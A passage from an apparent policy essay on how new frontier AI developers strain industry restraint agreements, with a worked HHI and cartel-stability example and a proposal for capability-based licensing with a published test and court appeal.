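Competition policy and collective restraint also conflict over new developers. Open-weight models, access to rented chips and exemptions for start-ups help newcomers, but each newcomer that reaches the frontier is another company that any agreement has to include. Licences, chip controls and barriers to distillation keep the number of frontier developers down, but leave customers and governments more dependent on the existing ones.

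Suppose four new firms enter a market of four frontier developers, and all eight have equal shares. The HHI falls from 2,500 to 1,250, which is good for customers. But the number of pairs that could have a dispute rises from 6 to 28, and the discount factor needed to sustain an agreement rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Blocking the newcomers would make the agreement easier to sustain, whether its members used it to prevent a disaster or to avoid competing.

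A legal rule that applies to any model with a given capability would reduce this conflict, because it would bind newcomers without needing their consent or keeping them out. FINRA's rules already work this way for thousands of brokers. But someone has to decide whether a newcomer's model passes, and that power can protect incumbents, as the airline regulator's did. Congress could require the regulator to approve any model that passes the same published test as the leaders' models, and let a rejected developer appeal in court.
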